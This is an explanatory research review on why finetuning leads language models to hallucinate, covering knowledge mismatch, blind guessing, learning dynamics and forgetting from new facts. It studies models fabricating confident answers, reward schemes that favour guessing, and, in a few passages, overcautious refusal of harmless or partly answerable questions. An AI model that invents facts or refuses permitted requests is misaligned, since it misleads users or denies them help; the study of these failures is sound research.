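Goldberg credited the core argument of his essay to Schulman's talk. He said it applies only when users ask for facts the model must know, not when they ask it to work from a supplied text or write a creative piece.

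Goldberg described two possible results of training a model on a question whose answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, which is normally the purpose of training, and learn to make things up. He argued that trainers can't avoid such questions because they don't know what the model knows. He concluded that supervised training alone can't produce truthful answers to factual questions and that developers "must use RL training".

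A model can learn to invent answers by training on true ones. If the labeler's answer is true but the model doesn't know the fact behind it, the model learns to reproduce the answer through a process that has no connection to the truth. On the next unfamiliar question, the same process produces another answer, which is probably wrong.

### Training on another model's answers

Schulman and Goldberg both drew a warning for developers who finetune small models on answers from larger ones, as Stanford did with Alpaca. The small model's knowledge will differ from the larger model's, so the training data will contain all four of these cases:

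| | Small model knows the fact | Small model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger model answers correctly** | learns to use its knowledge | learns to answer without knowing |
| **Larger model abstains** | learns to withhold an answer | learns to abstain correctly |

The problem remains even if the larger model has been carefully trained to abstain exactly when it should, because its answers reflect the limits of its own knowledge rather than the small model's. Schulman predicted that small models trained on such answers would hallucinate more often.

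*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) tested the prediction and found that, as predicted, models finetuned on data from larger models gave more wrong answers to questions they had not seen before. But a count of wrong answers includes both fabrication and factual forgetting, so a model that had lost some of its knowledge during training would also score worse. Either could also explain why the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but not its accuracy.

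### Does the model memorise the answer or learn the habit?

Goldberg wrote that his argument "provably holds", but only experiments can show whether training on an unfamiliar example teaches a model a general habit of inventing answers.

Several readers of his essay doubted this step. They pointed out that finetuning usually changes weights throughout the model, either directly or through LoRA, so training on the Han Solo example should make the model more likely to answer "Solo" later, just as reading about the film in pretraining would. They asked why finetuning would teach a model to lie if pretraining can teach it facts without doing so.

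Copying correct answers might teach a model to invent answers partly because the model can memorise an example and generalise from it at the same time. The same update can make "Solo" more likely after this question and a confident film title more likely after any question about a film. The tests on recent news events showed that finetuning can teach facts, but it does so slowly. It changes the form of answers within a few examples, so a model may learn the habit of answering long before it learns the fact.

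The comparison with pretraining also supports Gao's side of the argument. Text on the internet comes from writers who know things the model doesn't, so pretraining is also a kind of behaviour cloning with a knowledge mismatch. After "She was born in", a base model must predict some place name, even if it knows nothing about the woman. Gao said that hallucination already affected GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models. The tendency to guess may therefore come from pretraining, and supervised finetuning may only apply it to every question a user asks, in the voice of a helpful expert.

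Another reader pointed out that a model not yet able to add a 40-digit number to a 25-digit one may learn to do so from worked examples, even though it didn't know any of the answers beforehand. This is a fair limit on the argument, because the digits of a sum follow from the question. Generalising from unfamiliar answers is harmful only when no rule leads from the question to the answer, as with a chemist's birthplace.

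For facts like birthplaces, controlled experiments suggest that models generalise the habit of answering questions they don't know the answers to, and that their answers to new unfamiliar questions resemble the training answers for unfamiliar questions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also found in *FLAME*, a study of how to make alignment training more factual, that finetuning on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make a model more factual. This suggests that training on correct answers can do more than add knowledge.

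### Can trainers estimate what a model knows?

Goldberg also assumes that trainers don't know what the model knows. That holds for a labeler who writes an answer without ever seeing the model, but a team can find out by questioning the model before training it, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

The model's probabilities can also indicate whether it knows an answer. In the shop example, the 60–40 split shows that the model doesn't know the city, and developers, unlike the customer, can see that split. Schulman said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions.

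Weihs and colleagues built a training method on a similar idea. Alongside the main student, they train a second one that only tries to reproduce the teacher's actions from what the student can see. Where the second student succeeds with confidence, the teacher is probably not relying on hidden information, so the main student imitates the teacher. Elsewhere, the main student learns from rewards. The method requires a usable estimate of where copying will fail, but not a list of what the teacher knows.

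None of these estimates is exact, because a model may recall a fact under one wording of a question but not another, and a long answer can contain dozens of separate claims to check. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form: trainers will include some facts the model doesn't know without noticing, even if they check for them.

### The objection from InstructGPT

The reader who disputed Goldberg's argument with InstructGPT's results had a serious point. If SFT teaches models to hallucinate and RL cures them, the SFT model should have hallucinated more than GPT-3, and the RL model less than both. The paper's chart of labelers' judgements showed something else. OpenAI published these figures with its announcement:

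| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT (SFT and RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The paper itself gives InstructGPT's rate of made-up content as 21 per cent instead of 17.2, and neither document explains the difference. The SFT model had the lowest rate by a wide margin whichever figure is used.

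However, Ouyang and colleagues counted invented content only on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising. Summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction together accounted for only 8.7 per cent of the prompts that the team sorted by use, compared with 12.4 per cent for open questions.

The labeler who writes a summary and the model that learns from it both have the article in front of them. The labeler isn't using information the model lacks, so Gao's argument about mismatched knowledge gives no reason to expect invention. Goldberg likewise thought supervised training very effective for tasks based on a supplied text. The objection is good evidence against the unqualified claim that SFT makes models hallucinate, but not against Gao's argument.

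The figures also combine three model sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Another reader of Goldberg's essay reported that, in the separate charts in the paper's appendix, the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, and only slightly less. That is hard to reconcile with a combined gap of more than nine percentage points, unless the three sizes contributed very unequal numbers of answers.

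TruthfulQA is closer to the case in dispute, because models answer it from memory. The pattern reverses on this test, with SFT making almost no difference and RL nearly doubling the score. But TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and repeating a myth the model has learned is a different fault from inventing an answer to a question it has learned nothing about.

The paper's appendix contains a more informative result. In one version of the test, the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and also gave six solved questions. The largest models scored as follows:

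| Model (175 billion parameters) | True answers | True and informative answers | True but uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.8% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| SFT only | 85.2% | 20.6% | 64.6% |
| SFT and RL | 94.4% | 58.8% | 35.6% |
| SFT and RL, with some pretraining text mixed in | 61.0% | 31.5% | 29.5% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, and presumably consists mostly of replies such as "I have no comment". When told to hold back, the SFT model did so on nearly two-thirds of the questions, which suggests that SFT had not taught it to answer every question regardless of instructions. But it seems to have held back far too often, since an RL-trained model built on the same GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 58.8 per cent of the questions.

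This fits a more modest claim Schulman made in his talk, that behaviour cloning can teach a model to express uncertainty, but not when to express it. The results for RL are mixed, though. InstructGPT, the version in the last row, gave many more false answers under this prompt than the SFT model did.

### Is reinforcement learning required?

Whether Goldberg's conclusion holds depends partly on what counts as RL. He used the term for any method in which something outside the model scores the model's own answers. Suppose developers ask a base model 10,000 questions, mark its answers, change the target to "I don't know" for each question it got wrong, and then run ordinary supervised finetuning. Most researchers would call this supervised finetuning on better data, but Goldberg might call it RL because the marking is an external score. If he did, his claim would be close to true by definition.

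The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument under the narrower meaning, in which training directly raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. The argument shows that training must take account of the information the model has, which either rewards or well-chosen targets can do. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) makes a related point about models that wrongly treat their own actions as evidence. Retraining on demonstrations that depend only on what the model can observe removes the error. In the shop, this would mean collecting new replies from employees who can't see the customer's city and therefore ask for it. Ortega and colleagues also concluded that supervised learning can teach a model to treat its own actions differently from its observations, given suitable error signals.

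RL doesn't guarantee honesty either. Gao argued that it encourages calibration, meaning a match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because an overconfident agent earns less reward. But whether it does depends on the reward. Suppose the shop's model earns 1 point for naming the right city and nothing for naming a wrong one or asking a question. Naming Leeds then earns 0.6 points on average, so RL would teach the model to guess. If the model instead loses 2 points for a wrong city, naming Leeds earns −0.2 points on average, so asking is better. The model should then name a city only when it is more than two-thirds sure.

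Goldberg proposed rewards that strongly penalize wrong answers, but warned that they are hard to get right. Researchers at OpenAI later blamed hallucination on training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness when they produced the training data, which may help explain why RL increased the amount of made-up content in the model's summaries.

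Imitation can also make it harder for RL to find the honest answer. Weihs and colleagues imagined an agent facing four doors. The first earns 1 point, but opens only with a long code that the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each. Only the teacher knows which door earns 2 points, and it always opens that one. A student that copies the teacher picks among those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. If the student is then trained with RL, it must unlearn this habit and still discover the code, so it does worse than a student that never imitated the teacher.

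If SFT has made "I don't know" so unlikely that a language model never produces it, RL has no such answer to reward. Goldberg saw this problem and suggested training the model on supervised examples of saying "I don't know" before starting RL.

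## What does a finetuned model say when it does not know the answer?

When a finetuned model doesn't know an answer, its reply tends to resemble the target answers for training questions it couldn't answer either. It therefore tends to invent a fact if those targets stated facts, and to abstain if they were "I don't know". Training on one answer also makes similar answers to other questions more likely, so a model may reply to one question with material it learned from another.

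### A guess learned from other questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, divided training questions into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The base model already associates a familiar question with its answer, and finetuning can build on that association. An unfamiliar question offers little to build on. The model may eventually memorise the answer, but it can lower its loss sooner by learning which answers are common among the questions it can't answer. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

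$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target and $L$ is the loss. The formula gives the single set of answer probabilities, $P$, with the lowest total loss over these examples. Because $x_i$ doesn't appear in the loss, the guess is the same whatever the user asks.

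In supervised finetuning, the best guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar targets. If $q(y)$ is the share of answer $y$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log P(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the training data, so the loss is lowest when $P$ matches $q$ and the KL divergence is zero.

Suppose a training set has questions and answers on the birthplaces of 400 obscure chemists, 100 each from Leeds, Lyon, Turin and Graz. A model that can't tell the chemists apart minimises its average loss by giving each town a probability of 0.25. If we treat each answer as a single choice, the loss on every example is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The honest reply, "I don't know", is never a target, so training pushes its probability towards zero. Giving it 10 per cent would leave 22.5 per cent for each town and add −ln 0.9, or about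 0.11 nats, to the loss on every example.

If the target for all 400 chemists were "I don't know", the same reply would fit every example, so the loss on them could fall to zero without the model learning anything about chemistry. The model would only have to distinguish these chemists from the famous ones, whose targets would still be towns.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by using LoRA to finetune copies of Llama 2 7B that differed only in their training answers. One set of experiments used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. Before finetuning, they showed the base model a few solved questions and measured the probability it gave to the correct letter for each question. They counted a question as unfamiliar if this probability was below about 70 per cent, and balanced the training data so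 that half the questions were unfamiliar.

In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. After training, both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the answers of the model trained on the even spread moved towards 25 per cent for each letter, while the other model's moved towards half B and half C.

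The familiar examples seem to have had little influence on these guesses. In the whole training set weighted towards B and C, A and D were each the answer to 12.5 per cent of questions, and B and C were each the answer to 37.5 per cent. A model that had learned these overall frequencies would have guessed in the same proportions, but the finetuned model's guesses approached the proportions among the unfamiliar questions alone.

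For questions with open answers, the researchers used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training data:

| Training answers | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers to every question | More and more wrong answers |
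| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | No change in the tendency to abstain |

The wrong answers from the model trained only on correct answers prove little by themselves, because the base model usually failed on unfamiliar questions too. The most informative test used "I don't know" as the answer to randomly chosen training questions. The model saw just as many examples of abstaining but didn't learn when to abstain. It learned this only when the examples matched gaps in its own knowledge.

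Behaviour cloning can teach a model both to express uncertainty and when to express it, if the training targets depend on what the model knows. This qualifies Schulman's claim that it can teach only the first. Kang and colleagues also found that models had a learned fallback response after reinforcement learning, but that response depended on the rewards.

These experiments show what controls a finetuned model's guesses, but not whether finetuning makes false answers more common, because the researchers didn't compare the finetuned models' error rates with the base model's. Each model also trained on a single task, whereas a chat assistant trains on many at once.

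### How blind is the guess?

Taken literally, the formula predicts the same spread of answers to "Where was she born?" and "Who directed the film?" But a model can answer the first question with a place, and an Italian name may make it more likely to name somewhere in Italy. The MMLU experiment can't reveal this problem, because every question has the same four options. The TriviaQA results separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but don't show whether the wrong answers follow the spread in the training data.

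Kang and colleagues' tests of longer answers show that a model's guess can fit the question well and still be false. They finetuned Llama 2 7B to describe books and films in the style of a Wikipedia article's opening sentence. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show that the base model had little information about, the finetuned model described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. This is a plausible plot summary, but it doesn't describe the real show. The model gave about as much detail for less familiar titles as for familiar ones, but more of it was false. Overall, only 45 per cent of the facts in its plot summaries were true, compared with 47 per cent in biographies from a model trained in the same way.

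*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a guess forms and how it can go wrong. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other details. The models first learned how common each value was for each kind of detail. At this stage their loss equalled the entropy of those values, which is the loss expected from a model that knows these frequencies but nothing about the individual people. Their guesses depended on the kind of detail, but not yet on the person.

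Once the models began to learn about individuals, their guesses about people outside the training data got worse. They became confident in particular wrong values instead of spreading their probability over all the plausible ones, though they were still less confident than they were about people in the training data. In the chemist example, a model that gave one town 85 per cent without any evidence, and the other three 5 per cent each, would have an average loss of 2.29 nats, compared with 1.39 for the even guess. Kang and colleagues' models may have avoided this because their training data contained many questions they couldn't answer, so overconfidence would have raised their training loss. Zucchet and colleagues' models, by contrast, were gradually learning everyone in their data.

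Pretraining also affects which wrong answer a model gives. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked tuned models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured how well known each answer was by counting the languages in which it had a Wikipedia page. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was better known than the correct one in roughly 40 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the subject.

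The pattern was strongest for birthplaces, where only 13 per cent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were distinct. Some repetition is natural because many players come from the same cities, but the cities it wrongly named had a median of 186 pages, against 75 for the correct ones. Fame is only a partial explanation, because the film directors it wrongly named had a median of 5 pages, against 21 for the correct ones.

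More recent work suggests that models guess more on some kinds of question than on others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four tuned models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 3,000 questions about made-up people, places and things. The ideal reply to every question was to abstain, but one model, when asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, answered the United States.

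Lu and colleagues measured how well a single linear formula could convert a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer, for each of 15 kinds of question. They used real examples, such as actual landmarks and their countries. Models invented answers about made-up subjects more often for the kinds of question where the formula worked better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The researchers suggest that a model can apply such a formula to any name, including one it has never seen, and get a plausible country. It has no equally simple way to produce the name of a company's chief executive, so it may be more likely to abstain.

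These correlations don't establish the cause. Countries could also be easier to guess than chief executives because there are far fewer of them, although the researchers' checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may have made them abstain less often. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.81, so finetuning probably didn't create it. What a model guesses seems to depend heavily on pretraining, although finetuning can teach it whether to guess.

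### How training on one answer changes others

Kang and colleagues' account treats all unfamiliar examples as a group. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, instead studied how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For a prediction of a single token, they approximate the change as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

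Here $x$ is the training input, $y$ is its target, $x'$ is the other input, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for every possible token and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. $G$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target. With the minus sign in the formula, it pushes the target token up, most strongly when that token was unexpected, and pushes every other token down in proportion to its probability.
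2. $K$ determines how much of this push carries over to the other input. It is large when the same changes to the weights affect the model's scores on both inputs.
3. $A$ converts the changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Probabilities must sum to 1, so when some tokens gain, others lose.

Training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the digits look similar. A language model's input includes the answer so far, and the effects of all the tokens in the training answer add up.

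Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes the experiments in detail. The researchers finetuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions and answers from standard preference datasets. For 500 of the training questions, they tracked the probability of several possible answers as training went on:

| Answer paired with a training question | Change in its probability during SFT |
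|---|---|
| The question's own target | Rose throughout |
| A rephrasing of that target | Rose, then fell |
| A good answer to a question outside the training data | Rose, then fell |
| The target of a different training question | Rose throughout, but more slowly than the question's own target |
| The question's own target with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |

A rephrasing resembles the target, so its probability also rises at first. As the model learns the target, the gap $G$ shrinks, the upward push weakens, and the rephrasing loses probability to the target's exact wording. Shuffled words are too unlike the target to gain probability even at the start.

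The probability of the answer to a different training question keeps rising because the model also trains on that answer with its proper question, and part of the effect carries over. The good answer from outside the training data gets no such additional training, and its probability eventually falls. This comparison suggests that the model becomes more likely to reuse particular training answers, as well as their general style.

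If a model trains on the statement that one obscure chemist was born in Graz, it may therefore become more likely to name Graz when asked about another. The more similarly the model processes the two questions, the greater the risk. Ren illustrates this kind of error with a model that was asked for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model called "fscore", a function that doesn't exist in the popular software library it was using, though people use the word in forum posts about the calculation. The model probably learned the term in pretraining, so the example doesn't show that finetuning causes such errors.

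Ren offers the account only as a possible explanation for one type of hallucination. The experiments measured the probability of answers that the researchers supplied, not how often the models wrote those answers on their own. Even if an answer's probability rises a thousandfold, it may still be too low for the model to write it often. Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence about what models actually write. Their evaluators traced false phrases in models' answers to training examples about similar concepts.

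### A new colour for sand

In a more direct experiment, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced borrowed content on purpose (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a job or a food. One text made the fanciful claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers added each text separately to a model's training, putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They compared the keyword's probability in sentences on the same theme before and after training.

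A model trained on the vermilion text also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. It wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The effect was much weaker in sentences about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs, which fits Ren and Sutherland's claim that influence depends on similarity.

Sun and colleagues could use the probability a model gave a keyword before training to predict how far the keyword would spread. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to turn up in other answers, while more probable ones rarely did. The result held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and also when the researchers inserted the texts during instruction finetuning on Alpaca. Surprising facts may therefore be particularly risky in finetuning data, although the strange texts in these experiments were repeated in dozens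 of consecutive batches, far more than most training examples are.

A model can also learn false statements that it made up itself. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found this in Qwen3 and Olmo models during reinforcement learning, when a correct final answer earned a reward even though the reasoning before it contained false statements.

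### Questions the model can partly answer

Kang and colleagues acknowledged that their account works best for wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Under their cut-offs, for example, a TriviaQA question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 counted as unfamiliar, so the version with abstentions taught the model to answer it with "I don't know". A useful assistant might instead give its best guess and say that it is unsure.

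*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tested something similar in models that answer questions about videos. Some questions had a clear answer in the video, some had only clues, and some had neither. After training meant to teach it when to refuse, a 2-billion-parameter model refused 84.6 per cent of the questions with only clues. When its training targets included guesses for such questions, it refused only 47.1 per cent of them, and still refused more than 92 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Here too, the targets for uncertain questions changed how the model handled new ones, although evidence missing from a video isn't the same as knowledge missing from a model's weights.

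Ren and Sutherland's account suggests why a model trained to refuse some questions may also refuse others it could answer. If the model treats two questions alike, training it to refuse one should make it more likely to refuse the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to this problem in safety training, where models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It considers only the first token of the reply to keep the calculation manageable.

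Some wrong answers come from a failure to use knowledge the model has, rather than from guessing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. The models chose wrongly between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. For many of those errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts on their own.

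## Does finetuning on new facts damage facts the model already knew?

Finetuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it forget facts it does know. In the main experiments, most of the damage came late, as the model learned the new facts, and it was worst when the new facts were about things with familiar-looking names. Several changes to training prevent much of the loss. Some researchers think the loss happens because the model picks up a habit of answering without grounds, while others think new facts interfere with similar facts already stored.

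### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The team finetuned PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on short questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question is about one relation, such as where a place is or who founded a company. The team trained on 12 relations and kept seven others for a separate test.

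To find out what the model knew beforehand, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved questions about the same relation. For every prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK:

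| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind (HighlyKnown). When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan (MaybeKnown).

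An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a fact the model knew could be labelled Unknown because the model had paraphrased the answer. The team checked 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 per cent were wrong. Finetuned models later got at most 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions right, which also suggests that the label was usually accurate.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model could know, but decided against it. They argued that when a fact is new to a model, the model has usually heard of the person or place and lacks one detail, such as a birthplace. Facts about invented people would not represent those cases, and a false birthplace for a real person could contradict something the model already knew.

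### Little harm until the model learns the new facts

Every training set had 6,142 examples, and the researchers varied the share that were Unknown. They trained the model for 50 passes through the data, enough for it to answer every training question correctly. It learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones.

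When training stopped at that peak, models trained with the Unknown examples did about as well as models trained on the same data without them. After 50 passes, the models trained with Unknown examples did much worse, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

The most extreme training set contained nothing but Unknown examples. The table gives the accuracy of the model trained on it:

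| Test questions | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The overall fall was 11.7 points, but it was much larger among the facts the model had known best. The model forgot about four in ten of those, although none of the training examples contradicted them.

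A simple formula describes most of the variation across all the training sets and stopping points:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned so far. Learning known examples raises accuracy about as much as learning Unknown ones lowers it. For a training set with half of each, the formula predicts that learning all the Unknown examples lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. This matches the measured drop, from 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes. The formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

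Performance also fell on the seven relations left out of training. For example, a model trained on unfamiliar questions about where places are became worse at saying who founded companies. Losses on the seven relations were smaller, at up to 6 points compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. In the matching formula, the gain from known examples was 3.2 and the loss from Unknown ones was 3.0.

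Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, with full finetuning and short answers. Higher and lower learning rates gave similar results.

### Why half-known facts made the best training examples

Training only on MaybeKnown examples gave higher accuracy than training only on HighlyKnown examples, which are facts the model already knew perfectly. At the best stopping point, accuracy was 43.6 per cent after MaybeKnown training and 40.5 per cent after HighlyKnown training. Almost all of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9 per cent and 60.1 per cent respectively. Both models answered more than 98 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly.

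A MaybeKnown example seems to give the model practice in retrieving a fact it can't always recall. It is also less risky than an Unknown example. The model trained on MaybeKnown examples lost only 0.4 points between its best stopping point and the end of training, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Kaplan and colleagues found that finetuning a model only on HighlyKnown facts also lowered its accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones, from about 16 per cent to between 4 and 5. They suggest the model had learned a way of retrieving facts that suits well-established knowledge but makes weaker knowledge harder to retrieve. Removing every unfamiliar fact from the training data therefore doesn't protect everything the model knows.

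These results also bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis. All the training sets taught the same simple format of a question and a short answer, but the choice of facts affected how much of its existing knowledge the model could use. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but that finetuning teaches more than a format.

### The same loss in other models

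Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment with newer open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts about four relations, such as which country a place is in and what language a book is written in. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts about the same relations.

In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy did not fall in this way and finished at 95.8 per cent. So the loss came from learning the new facts, not from finetuning on questions and answers alone.

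Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points compared with training on known facts alone. Losses were larger on facts the models knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown facts, both larger models lost 18 to 19 points, and the small model lost about 21.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports the same kind of forgetting in a more specialised biomedical task. The model had to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, to their identifier codes. It got 43 terms right before finetuning, but 24 of these went wrong during finetuning. Terms included in the training data were 90 per cent less likely to go wrong than terms left out. The sample is small, but the result suggests that developers can protect particular facts by including them in the finetuning data.

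### Place-like names and random codes

Finetuning on new facts might damage old ones because the model has limited room, because it learns to answer without grounds, or because the new facts interfere with how it stores similar ones. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

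The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. Its score on real places it had known fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by at most 4 after a million facts about codes. The drops were about the same when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with made-up ones or codes, at 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and about 4 for coded ones.

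A model that had run out of room should have forgotten old facts in both conditions, so the result counts strongly against that explanation, at least at this scale. To check whether forgetting depended on the degree of resemblance, the team made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. Before any finetuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

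| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses increased with a similarity that existed before training. All these tests used only the relation between a place and its country. That made the comparison cleaner, but similarity of names may matter less for other kinds of facts.

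### How learning one fact can overwrite another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that links each subject to an answer. The model's internal representation of a subject acts as a key. The model scores every possible answer for that key and outputs the one with the highest score. Similar subjects have overlapping keys, so a change meant for one also affects the others.

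A training step on a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The first part, through the first pair of angle brackets, is the push towards or away from answer $y$. It depends on the learning rate $\eta$, on the internal direction $u_a$ that favours the new fact's answer, and on $\bar{u}$, the average direction of the answers the model currently expects. The last part is the overlap between the keys of the new and old subjects, and the push affects the old fact only in proportion to this overlap.

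Suppose the model scores Italy 0.5 higher than Greece as the country for Milan (all the numbers in this example are invented). Finetuning then teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece by raising Greece's score for Bergadena by 1.0. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 0.7, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place has a code instead of an ordinary name and the overlap is 0.1, Greece's score for Milan rises by only 0.1. Italy still leads by 0.4, so the model still answers correctly.

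With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel out. What remains grows with the square root of

$$S = M\,\overline{\rho^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts and $\overline{\rho^2}$ is their average squared overlap with the old one. The risk of forgetting rises with $S$ and falls with the old fact's margin. This fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts, which presumably had smaller margins to begin with.

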